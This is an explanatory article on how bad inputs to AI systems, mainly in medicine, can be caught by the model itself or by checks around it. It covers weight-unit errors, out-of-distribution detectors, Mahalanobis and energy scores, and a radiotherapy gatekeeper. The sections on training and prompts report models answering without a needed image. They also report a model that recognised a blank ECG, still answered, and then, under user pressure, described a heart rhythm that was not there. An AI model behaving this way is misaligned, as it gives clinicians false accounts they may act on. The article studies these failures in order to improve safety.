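# Detecting bad inputs to AI: in the model or in the system around it

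## What counts as a bad input, and where a check can sit

A bad input to an AI system is one the system should not act on as it stands, because the input is corrupt, wrong, missing, misplaced or unlike anything the model was built for. Engineers can catch such inputs in two ways. In model-level detection, the model that does the task also signals that its input is suspect, through its confidence, internal features or words. In system-level detection, a separate component or a person checks the input before, alongside or after the model. Much of the research comes from medicine, aviation and driving, where the choice matters most because a wrong output can injure someone.

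### A weight in the wrong unit

Suppose a patient weighs 154 pounds, which is 70 kilograms, and a nurse types 154 into a field meant for kilograms. A dosing program multiplies the weight by 1 mg per kg and returns 154 mg, when the patient should get 70 mg. The program worked correctly on a bad input.

The simplest defence is a range check that rejects any weight below 20 kg or above 300 kg. It passes this value, since some people do weigh 154 kg. Lowering the upper limit to 150 kg would catch this error, but it would also reject every patient who really weighs 155 kg, and it would still miss a 60 kg woman whose weight was entered as 132. Limits at the extremes also raise false alarms for unusual patients. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, a 2011 account of dosing software for children, describes a hospital where many patients had very low weights from chronic illness and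 a growing number were obese, so the software's designers had to create alerts that prescribers would not tire of.

Comparing the new entry with last month's weight works better. If the record shows 71 kg, the new entry implies that the patient's weight has more than doubled in a month, and any sensible limit on change will stop it. This check needs an earlier weight, which a new patient may not have.

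A language model that reads the whole record might point out the jump, or it might return 154 mg without comment. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, five models flagged between 45% and 79% of the prescriptions with wrong usage or dosage. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, found that 13 of 15 models did worse than chance at telling erroneous clinical notes from their corrected versions.

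Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, reviewed 1,291 weight-related reports from Pennsylvania health facilities and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300 of them (23.2%). Only 11 of the 1,291 reports involved harm to a patient. In one case, a physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kg for a patient who was to receive alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The pharmacy prepared the dose from that weight, and the nurses used the same weight to verify it. The infusion had run for about 50 minutes before anyone noticed the error. The patient received roughly 15.6 mg too much, bled into the chest and needed a breathing tube. A check cannot detect a wrong input if it relies on that same input to decide what is correct.

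One hospital replaced all its scales with metric-only ones after a serious harm event, but errors continued because staff still made mistakes converting and transcribing weights, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Catching Weight Errors in Real-Time*. The hospital then added two alerts to the health record. One fires when height and weight give an extreme body mass index, and the other fires when a weight differs greatly from earlier ones. If the patient in the worked case were 1.75 m tall, the index would be about 50 instead of 23, so either alert might fire. For patients under 18, NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors, recommends software that compares the entered weight with an expected one, for instance from a growth chart.

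### Kinds of bad input

A wrong unit is one kind of bad input among several, and different evidence exposes each. The same weight field can go wrong in all of these ways:

| Kind | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or wrong type | "7o", with a letter in place of the zero | A check of type and format |
| Wrong unit | 154 pounds entered as 154 kg | An earlier weight, or the patient's height |
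| Missing or stale | An empty field, or a weight from three years ago | A completeness check, or the date of measurement |
| Wrong patient | The weight of the person in the next bed | The patient's identity, or other fields in the record |
| Out-of-distribution | A correct 4.9 kg for an infant, sent to a model for adults | Knowledge of the training data |
| Plausible but false | 62 kg from a scale that reads 10 kg low | A second instrument |
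| Planted by an attacker | A weight altered on purpose, within the usual limits | A trusted copy, or a log of who changed the value |

Corrupt and missing values are usually visible in the record itself, so software with no medical knowledge can find them. A missing unit is harder to detect because the number still looks complete. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested 17 language models and found that notes without units, especially notes that also used abbreviations, could substantially degrade the models' handling of numbers. A value can go stale when an update in one computer system does not reach another. Bailey and colleagues describe a patient on heparin, a blood thinner, whose dose was based on a weight of 82 kg when the patient weighed 68 kg. New weights in that hospital's health record did not pass automatically to the pharmacy's system.

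A value entered from the wrong patient's record may still fall within the normal range. Fukui, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the feasibility of anomaly detection for dose management*, studied records of PET-CT scans at a Japanese hospital. Each record held a body weight, a dose of radioactive tracer and a radiation dose from the CT scanner. Separate limits on each field caught a weight mistyped as 448 kg, but missed a record in which staff had entered another patient's CT dose for a 4.9 kg child, because that dose was normal for an adult.

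To catch such cases the researchers scored the three fields together with Hotelling's T², a measure of how far a record lies from the average once the usual relations among its fields are allowed for:

$$T^2 = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here *x* is the record's three values, *μ* their averages, and *Σ* the matrix of how the fields vary together. A mismatch between fields, such as an adult's CT dose beside a small body, raises the score. An unusual body size also tends to raise it, even when every entry is correct, because the score grows with distance from the average patient. The child's record scored 17.2. Fukui and colleagues set their threshold at exactly that score, which is partly why the record was flagged. Their two best methods between them also flagged 27 other records in the training data. These were unusual enough to deserve a look, but only three contained typing errors.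 The rest were real examinations with unusual doses, such as a repeat scan after the patient had moved.

The same caution applies to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which a model was trained. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides tests of OOD detection for medical images. One test uses a model that separates Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on one type of brain MRI. A brain with a stroke lesion counts as "near" OOD because it resembles the training images. So does a CT scan of the same brain. An MRI of the heart or abdomen is "far" OOD and should be easier to spot. Models often still give confident answers on OOD inputs.

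Being unfamiliar to the model and being outside the system's intended use are separate conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. A model may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should discard incorrect predictions, and that good scores on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can give a false impression of safety. The record of 154 kg may not be OOD if the training data included heavy patients.

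Plausible but false values are the hardest to catch from the data alone. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, a nurse weighed a patient twice on the same scale, got 62 kg both times and dosed heparin accordingly. A bed scale on the next ward gave 72.2 kg. The nurse then stepped on the first scale herself and found it was off by 10 kg, an error the second weighing had missed because it used the same scale.

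In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) define an adversarial input as a deliberate modification of ordinary data that makes a model fail with high confidence. Their example is black lines painted on a road so that a car's model mistakes them for a lane. They expect such inputs to fool general-purpose monitors, so they recommend specific defences.

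### One odd case and drift

All of these can happen to a single record, whereas drift is a gradual or sudden change in the stream of inputs and needs a different kind of test. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) separates anomalies in individual inputs, where even one can cause a sudden and severe failure, from shifts in the whole distribution, which tend to reduce performance gradually. To find a shift, a monitor compares a recent window of data with a reference window and raises an alarm when a statistical measure of the difference exceeds a limit.

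If a clinic's new scales start exporting weights in pounds instead of kilograms, the average recorded weight might jump from 75 to 165, and the comparison of windows will show the change at once. It will not show one nurse's slip, because a single patient entered at 154 kg instead of 70 kg moves the average of 1,000 records by only 0.084 kg.

Drift can also occur when every record is correct. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for studying drift, sorts it into three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because a laboratory alters its testing protocol. In prior shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as with a seasonal disease. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, as when a new treatment alters the course of an illness. In all three, a check that examines records one at a time can pass them all while the model's predictions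 get worse.

### Four places for a check

The first place for a check is the task model's own output. A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its answer, and its operator can withhold answers that score too low. A language model can explain what is wrong with the input. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for medical calculations whose training targets include refusals as well as results. Given a patient record and a question, it returns either a supported figure with its derivation or a refusal that identifies the missing or conflicting evidence. In the worked case, such a refusal depends on the input containing the conflict. If the model receives the number 154 and the dosing rule but not last month's weight, it has nothing to compare the number with.

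A second place for a check is at the model's internal features, the numbers a neural network computes between input and answer. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They ran the model on its training images, kept the features from correct detections, grouped them and drew a box around each group. The detector raises an alarm when a new image produces features outside the boxes.

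A detector in this second place blurs the line between the two designs, because it is separate software but takes its evidence from the task model. Ferreira and colleagues call such detectors external, while Hodge and colleagues treat a detector that uses the model's features as part of the model. Under the definitions at the start of this section, such a detector counts as model-level, because its signal comes from the model. Dario and colleagues point out that an alarm from internal features cannot show whether the input was bad or the model misread a good one. The classification also matters for maintenance, because replacing the task model makes the boxes invalid but does not affect a comparison with last month's weight.

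The third place for a check is an independent component. This may be input validation, which applies fixed checks of type, format, range, unit, completeness and consistency before the model runs. It may also be a gatekeeper, a separate model or rule that decides whether the input may reach the task model. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a gatekeeper in a system that turns photographs of prescriptions into medication cards. It rejects a poor photograph and asks the user for another. A gatekeeper can ship in the same product as the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, distinguishes an AI model from the medical device that contains it.

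Independence has a drawback, since a component can check only the data it receives. For the runway model, Dario and colleagues also wrote a rule that compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, and a second check on the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edges of each image. They then degraded the test images with fog, blur and noise and left the position data unchanged. The position rule does not use the images, so it could not detect these changes. Detecting them would require the image check or the detector inside the model.

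The fourth place is the clinic's workflow, where people can check the input against facts that no field contains. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority has observed that clinicians often catch pound-for-kilogram errors because they know the patient and the gap is so large, but it calls reliance on their vigilance insufficient. In one report that Bailey and colleagues collected, an emergency department weighed a child on a bed at 21.7 kg. The mother said that this did not seem accurate, but no step in the workflow required staff to act on her warning. They recorded the weight anyway, and the ward later measured 39.8 kg.

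### How to measure a check

Sensitivity is the share of bad inputs that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good inputs that it flags. If 20 of 1,000 records are bad, a check that flags 16 of them has a sensitivity of 80%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 good records, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Most of its alarms are still false, because bad records are rare.

Both figures depend on what counts as a bad input. Suppose a detector flags a blurred image that the runway model reads correctly. A test of OOD detection would count that as a success, but Guérin and colleagues recommend testing whether a detector catches wrong predictions, and such a test would count it as a false alarm. Two published sensitivities may therefore measure different abilities.

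Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad input above a random good one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. If two bad inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, there are six possible pairs. The bad input scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

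A detector can have a perfect AUROC and still have a poor threshold. One detector in the PET-CT study reached an AUROC of 1.0 on 499 test records, but at the threshold Fukui and colleagues had chosen, it flagged nine records to catch two errors. Two errors are also very few to judge a detector by.

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often a condition occurs, so that about 80 of every 100 patients it assigns a risk of 0.8 have it. A model can become less well calibrated when it is used in a different hospital. Guan and colleagues give the example that a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) may underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20% do. Calibration is also an average over many cases, so a single unreadable scan given a probability of 0.99 hardly changes it.

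## The case for having the model notice bad inputs itself

The main argument for having the model that does the task also check its input is that it receives the whole input. Suppose a patient's weight of 154 pounds was entered in the record as 154 kg. If the record also shows a weight of 71 kg last month, a reader has good reason to doubt the entry. The same entry looks right for another patient whose earlier weights were around 150 kg and who has a referral for weight-loss surgery. A model that reads the full record could stop the first patient's dose and let the second's through, while a limit on the weight field treats both patients alike.

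Engineers can write rules that combine fields, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A record with 40 fields has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and in the Japanese PET-CT study, a rule needed three fields to catch an adult's dose in a child's record. Free text has no fields, so nobody can list in advance all the ways a discharge letter might contradict itself. For images, a rule can reject a photograph that is too dark, but it cannot describe every skin disease that a model never learned. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) cites a dermatology study in which hundreds of conditions, each too rare for the model to learn as a separate class, together made up about 20% of the cases.

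A capable model can also give the reason for its warning. A range check returns "value out of range", and the nurse has to work out why. A language model could return "This weight has more than doubled in a month. Is the figure in pounds?", which the nurse can answer in seconds.

### Confidence and energy

Most research on how a model can signal a bad input concerns classifiers, which produce one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

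$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_i e^{f_i}}$$

Here *f*ₖ is the logit for class *k*. The oldest detector, maximum softmax probability, raises an alarm if the largest of these probabilities is low. Suppose a model chooses among three diagnoses. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94, so the case passes, while logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.40, so the case goes to a person.

Softmax uses only the gaps between logits, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 also give 0.94. The energy score keeps the information that softmax drops. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, give it as

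$$E(x)=-T\,\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where *T* is a constant that the designer chooses. With *T* = 1, the logits 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07, and the logits 14, 11 and 10 have an energy of −14.07. If familiar images usually score near −14, the first input deserves suspicion even though the model is 94% confident about it.

Both scores assume that a model responds more weakly to unfamiliar inputs. For a large class of networks, theory predicts the opposite far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is a patchwork of finitely many linear functions, and within each patch every logit changes at a constant rate as the input is scaled up.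 An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers therefore eventually enters a patch that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between one logit and the others grows without limit, and softmax gives that logit's class a probability that approaches 1.

To see the effect in one dimension, suppose a model has two classes with logits *x* and 0.5*x*, and its training data lies between 0 and 2. Its top probability is 0.62 at *x* = 1, 0.993 at *x* = 10 and 0.99995 at *x* = 20, although the last two inputs are far outside the training data. The energy falls from −1.47 at *x* = 1 to −20 at *x* = 20, so in this example the distant input would also look more familiar by its energy score.

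Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every starting input, as long as no patch gives two classes identical rates. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum, but a mistyped laboratory result can be arbitrarily large unless software limits it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) prevents the effect by adding an extra class to the network, whose probability comes to dominate as the input moves away from the data.

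Images can still mislead a model in practice. Park and colleagues gave photographs of faces to a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types, and it labelled every face a vascular lesion. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a model to name the instrument visible in videos of human gallbladder surgery. When it answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar footage and 94% on footage of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed different instruments. Detectors that used the model's outputs to flag the pig footage had an average AUROC of 0.34, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

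### Distance between features

Other detectors use the model's internal features instead of its answer. They record the features of the training inputs and measure how far a new input's features are from them.

The best known is the Mahalanobis detector. It has the same form as the T² score of the PET-CT study, but it applies to features instead of recorded fields, and it has a separate centre for each class:

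$$M(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here *φ(x)* is the feature vector of the input, *μ*_c is the average feature vector of class *c*, and *Σ* describes how the features vary together within classes. The detector computes the distance from *φ(x)* to each class average and keeps the smallest.

Suppose a network has only two features, and one class has its centre at (0, 0) and another at (6, 6). Within each class both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together:

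$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad d^2=\frac{a^2-1.6\,ab+b^2}{0.36}$$

where *a* and *b* are the differences between the input's two features and the class centre. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the first centre in the ordinary sense, at 2.83. For (2, 2) the formula gives (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4. For (2, −2) it gives (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40. The second centre is further from both points, at 17.8 and 80, so 4.4 and 40 are the final scores. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of a class's own inputs lie within 5.99 of its centre. A detector with that threshold passes the first point and flags the second, because the second breaks the usual relation between the two features.

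This calculation depends on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose a hospital has two scanners, and one feature clusters around −3 for the first scanner and around 3 for the second. The average is 0, so an input with a value of 0 gets a perfect Mahalanobis score although no training image looked like it. The nearest-neighbour detector avoids the problem by measuring the distance from the new input to its *k*-th closest training input:

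$$D_k(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(z_k)\rVert$$

In the two-scanner example it returns about 3, which is large compared with the spacing within either cluster. But it requires storing the features of every training image, and Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this raises a question of patient privacy.

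Ensembles measure disagreement instead of distance. A team trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points and gives each the same input. If five networks put the chance of pneumonia at 0.91, 0.93, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, they agree. If their outputs are 0.95, 0.30, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.60, the training data probably did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less compute, runs one network several times with different units switched off at random. Neither method helps when all the versions make the same mistake.

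### Which methods work on medical images

Early comparisons gave conflicting results. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) describes models trained to find fluid around the lungs in X-rays of patients without medical devices, then tested on X-rays of patients with pacemakers. For one network, the AUROC for detecting the pacemakers was 0.58 with softmax, 0.60 with an ensemble of three networks, and 0.57 with Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer. Mahalanobis distance at the best layer reached 0.75, but nobody could have known beforehand which layer that would be. When the researchers added grey squares or white rings to X-rays, each was easiest to detect at a different depth, and the layer weights that suited one made the other harder to detect.

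Woodland and colleagues got very different results with models that outline the liver. On 27 MRI scans from one cancer centre, softmax and an ensemble each scored 0.96, and Monte Carlo dropout separated good from bad scans perfectly. The two studies defined a bad input differently, which may explain much of the gap. The liver study counted a scan as bad if the model outlined the liver poorly, while the chest study counted every pacemaker, including those in X-rays that the model read correctly. A model's uncertainty about its task is naturally a better guide to failure at that task than to the presence of an unfamiliar object. With a retrained model and 352 scans from a second hospital, softmax scored 0.57, against 0.87 for nearest neighbours. Only seven of those scans counted as bad, so both figures are uncertain.

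The liver study provides some of the clearest evidence that the Gaussian assumption can fail. On the raw features, Mahalanobis distance averaged about 1,200 for the training scans and about 1.5 billion for new scans, whether the model handled them well or badly. Its AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.87 for nearest-neighbour distance on the same features. Part of the problem was that the researchers had only 337 training scans to estimate a covariance matrix whose inverse took up 75.5 gigabytes. After they compressed the features, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.93.

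*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports a more specific fault in classifiers of everyday photographs. If high-dimensional features were Gaussian, feature vectors within a class would have nearly the same length. In several strong networks, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes, and extreme values were much more common than the Gaussian assumption allows. An input with a short feature vector got a small distance whether or not it was familiar. Plain black and single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, so the detector could accept an image that any person would reject.

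Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its own length before computing the averages and *Σ*. Across 44 networks, this reduced the share of OOD images that passed from 42.5% to 34.9%, at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images. In three networks, the original distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, while the corrected version failed on none. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a system for slides from animal drug tests that uses the same correction. It sets a separate threshold for each class, because a single threshold would reject many abnormalities that the model was trained to recognize.

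Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on medical images, including microscope slides, surgical videos and brain scans. Detectors that used the model's features did better than those that used softmax or energy, although several output-based detectors did well on everyday photographs. A method that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers scored highest on the hardest medical cases, at 0.96. However, it had learned its layer weights from examples of the same kinds of OOD images that appeared in the test. It also did much better when the scanner changed than when only the type of cancer cell changed, so part of its success came from recognising equipment.

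*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes a detector, PRISM, that doesn't need such examples. PRISM takes features from early, middle and late layers, scales each layer's vector to length one and joins the vectors. It then finds the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. For a new input, it multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by a measure of how much of the input falls outside them. The table gives mean AUROC on three groups of tests.

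| Detector | Medical images | Everyday images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis with length correction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| PRISM | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

PRISM adds less than 1% to the time a network needs to process each image in batches of 16 or more, so speed is no reason to omit it. At a 5% false-alarm rate on the medical tests, it still missed 21% of the OOD images. Subtler cases are much harder: on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a set of OOD photographs from within a standard collection, the best detector that works on trained classifiers missed 64.4% at the same false-alarm rate, and neither a larger network nor a newer score solved the problem.

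### How a language model can notice

A language model can use its knowledge of the subject and report a problem in words. Most simply, it can compare facts within the prompt, such as a weight of 71 kg in one note and 154 kg in another. It can also compare the prompt with what it learned in training. For example, a note may record that a surgeon amputated a patient's right leg above the knee, while a later line reports a strong pulse in the right foot. Spotting this error requires knowing that the amputation removed the foot, because no two numbers conflict.

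A model that finds a problem can respond in several ways, some safer than others. It can give the dose and add that the weight looks doubtful, but this leaves a wrong number on the screen for a busy reader to copy. It can abstain, which removes the number but may leave the nurse not knowing what to fix. It can also withhold the dose and ask for the fact that would resolve the problem, such as "Is 154 in pounds or kilograms?"

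Models that accept images could in principle run the checks that a radiologist makes before interpreting a scan. *MedObvious* (2026) tests this skill. In each of its 1,880 tasks, a model must judge whether any image in a small set breaks the expected pattern, for example by showing the wrong body part or being the wrong way up. The 17 models tested were unreliable. Several reported faults in sets that had none, and accuracy fell as the sets grew. Results also differed between multiple-choice and open questions, so the scores partly reflect how models respond to the format. The paper recommends treating such checks as a separate skill that developers should establish before a model goes into use.

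### How training and prompts change the response

Training can discourage a model from reporting a bad input even when it could recognise one. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. If the model gets an unreadable scan and four options, guessing earns 0.25 points on average and declining earns nothing. If the developer instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing earns −0.5 on average, and declining becomes the better choice. Guha Roy and Ren used a similar idea in their evaluation. They deducted a full point for a wrong diagnosis, half a point for declining a case that the model should have handled, and nothing for declining one outside its range.

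If every training example pairs a question with a diagnosis, the model gets no training in declining to answer. For this reason, the training targets for LingSante MedGuard, the 2026 model for medical calculations, included refusals. A developer also needs matching examples with sound inputs, since a model trained only on faulty ones may learn to report faults where there are none, an error several models made on *MedObvious*.

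*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gives an example of how a strong tendency to answer can lead models to respond without an input they need. Five models received a medical image with five possible diagnoses, and all correctly chose dermatomyositis. The researchers then removed the image, shuffled the options and added "Unknown", which was now the correct answer. Three models chose dermatomyositis again, and a fourth, GPT-5, chose porphyria. Only GPT-4o responded that it could not view an image and asked for a description. Newer models have since replaced all five, and one question cannot establish how often such errors occur, but a score on the original question alone would not have shown the difference between the models.

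The wording of a conversation can also lead a model to abandon a correct report of a bad input. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gives a transcript in which a model received a blank image in place of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model correctly replied that the image was empty and that in a real examination it would ask for the proper one, but it still chose option C. When the user asked whether it was sure, it described an irregular heart rhythm in the blank image and changed its answer to B. Two turns later, the user asked the same question, and the model conceded that the image looked empty and that it had tried to see something that might not be there.

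The image stayed the same throughout this exchange, so the model's reports changed because of the user's pressure. The first reply matters more for design because the model recognised the fault and still gave an answer. Recognising a bad input and declining to act on it are therefore separate behaviours, and a developer who measured only recognition would have recorded a success. A prompt that calls for a letter from A to E also leaves no proper way to decline, and the obvious remedy is to add an option for declining.

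### The objection from self-monitoring

The main objection to this design is that the model must detect a bad input using the same judgement that the input distorts. A model that checks its own reading is like the Pennsylvania nurse who weighed a patient twice on the same faulty scale. If the network mistakes a robotic instrument for a grasper, the features that cause the error also produce its high confidence.

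Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns to separate its classes, which doesn't require it to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Detectors based on confidence treat uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but a classifier can be unsure about an ambiguous X-ray of a familiar kind and confident about an unfamiliar one. Detectors based on features measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, but the network may discard the detail that makes an input unusual. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training with examples of outliers do not fix this mismatch.

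Gutbrod and colleagues found that even the highest-scoring detector had difficulty distinguishing surgical frames with moderate smoke from clear ones. The smoke often lay in areas without instruments, and the network's task was to name the instrument, so it probably encoded little about the rest of the picture. They suggest that a model trained to name organs might have registered the smoke more strongly. If so, a model's ability to detect a bad input depends on which parts of the image its task required it to use.

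Defenders of model-level detection reply that developers can train and test it separately from the task. A Mahalanobis detector compares measurements taken from the network with a fixed record of the training data, so it doesn't rely on the network's own confidence. PRISM takes some of those measurements from early layers, which still contain details that the final answer doesn't reflect. Developers can also train the network itself to be less confident on bad inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on them. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and unrelated pictures and left accuracy on the original task about the same.

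Guha Roy and Ren tested the reply on realistic cases. They trained a skin model on 26 common conditions and 68 rare ones labelled as outliers, then tested it on 65 other rare conditions it had never seen. Training the model both to name each condition and to separate common from rare gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the usual method of putting all rare conditions into one "reject" class. So the model had learned something about rarity that carried over to new diseases. Even so, when a common case was paired with a rare one, the model ranked the common case as more suspicious about one time in five.

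This evidence counters the strongest version of the objection, that a model cannot report on an input it misreads, but it does so better for classifiers than for language models. A feature detector stays the same whatever the user types, while a language model writes its warning and its answer in the same reply, under the same pressures, as the blank ECG showed. Testing the warning and the answer separately can at least show which one failed.

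The reply also weakens the original case. A model that notices bad inputs is appealing because nobody has to list the faults in advance, yet training it to notice them requires examples. Krumpl and colleagues found that when a detector learns its layer weights from one set of OOD images, the weights can change substantially with the choice of set, and they may not suit other kinds of fault. PRISM avoids this by using only familiar images but, unlike a language model, it cannot write a question to the nurse. So far, there is much less evidence that a language model will do so reliably.

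## The case for building the checks around the model

A strong reason to put checks outside the model is that fixed rules are predictable. A rule that rejects weights above 300 kg does so for every patient, however the user words the request. An engineer can state in advance what the rule must do, test that it does, and show the results to an auditor. For a rule that accepts 20 to 300 kg, six tests cover nearly everything: 19.9, 20, 300 and 300.1 kg, an empty field, and a letter in place of a digit. Testing a neural network takes far more effort and proves less. Even if a network catches all of 300 faulty scans, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

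A separate check can also outlast the model. A hospital that replaces its dosing model can keep the weight rule, and the rule's old test results remain valid. Warnings from the model itself need new tests with every version, because an update that improves the doses may also change the warnings.

Finally, a separate check can catch bad inputs that the model misses. Suppose each misses 20% of bad inputs. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of bad inputs get past both, but if they miss the same inputs, 20% still get through. Separation makes the lower figure possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the Pennsylvania alteplase case, the pharmacy and the nurses worked separately from the physician, but all of them relied on the same wrong weight.

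### One scan through the pipeline

Engineers usually arrange such checks in a sequence, with each check doing a different part of the work. Radiotherapy provides an example. Some hospitals plan prostate radiotherapy from MRI alone. Planning also requires the information that a CT scan would give, so software generates a "synthetic CT" from the MRI. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a patient's metal hip implant had wiped out the signal in a large part of the MRI. A clinically approved program still generated a synthetic CT, although it is not intended for patients with hip implants. It filled the gap with soft tissue and left out the bone.

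Suppose the same scan enters a pipeline of seven stages. The format and metadata check reads the file's header, which lists the body part, the type of scan and the scanner. It can reject a damaged file or a brain scan, but not a file whose header is wrong. The implant scan passes because it is a pelvic MRI made with the usual protocol.

The range and unit check covers numbers such as the slice thickness, the number of slices and the patient's weight. It would stop a thickness of 25 mm where the protocol calls for 2.5 mm. It doesn't catch a wrong number within the limits, or the implant scan, whose numbers are all correct.

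Checking a scan against the patient's record could keep an unsuitable scan from reaching the program. If the record lists a hip replacement and someone has written a rule excluding such patients, the check stops the scan. It can also catch a scan filed under the wrong name if the sex, age or scheduled examination doesn't match. The check misses a hip replacement if the patient had the operation at another hospital and nobody entered it in the record.

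The gatekeeper model takes the image itself as input, so it can respond to the missing signal even when the record doesn't show it. But it may also reject an image of a healthy patient with unusual anatomy, or accept one with a fault that looks like normal variation.

If the scan reaches the task model, the model's confidence or internal features may indicate a problem, but in this case the model could also generate the false tissue.

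An output check then tests the result against facts that hold for any patient. A synthetic CT of the pelvis with bone on one side and none on the other should fail, whatever the cause. This check doesn't need a list of input faults, but it can't detect a wrong output that looks plausible.

The log records the input, the software versions, the result of each check and any decision to override one. Someone can use it later to find patterns, such as 12 rejected scans in a month that all came from one scanner, but it doesn't stop a bad input when it arrives.

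Each added check adds false alarms. Three checks that each flag 5% of good scans will stop about 14% of them if their errors are unrelated. Fixed format rules add few false alarms because a well-formed file always passes. Most false alarms come from the statistical checks.

### A gatekeeper for radiotherapy scans

Kadhim and colleagues trained their gatekeeper only on normal scans, so they did not need examples of each fault. One network compresses every slice of a scan into a grid of codes, and another learns to predict hidden codes from the codes around them. For a new scan, the software hides some of the codes, replaces them with the network's predictions and builds a "healed" picture of what the area would normally look like. The anomaly score counts the pixels where the healed picture clearly differs from the real one, plus those whose codes the network rated as improbable. Improbable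 codes were better for detecting implants, while comparing the pictures worked better for noise and movement.

Researchers trained the pelvic version on 384 scans from one scanner at a Swedish hospital. Its AUROC was 0.97 on artificially degraded scans and 0.95 on real anomalies. At a threshold that flagged 5% of normal scans, it caught about 91% of both the artificial and the real anomalies. A version for brain scans, tested on images from varied scanners, had an AUROC of 0.81.

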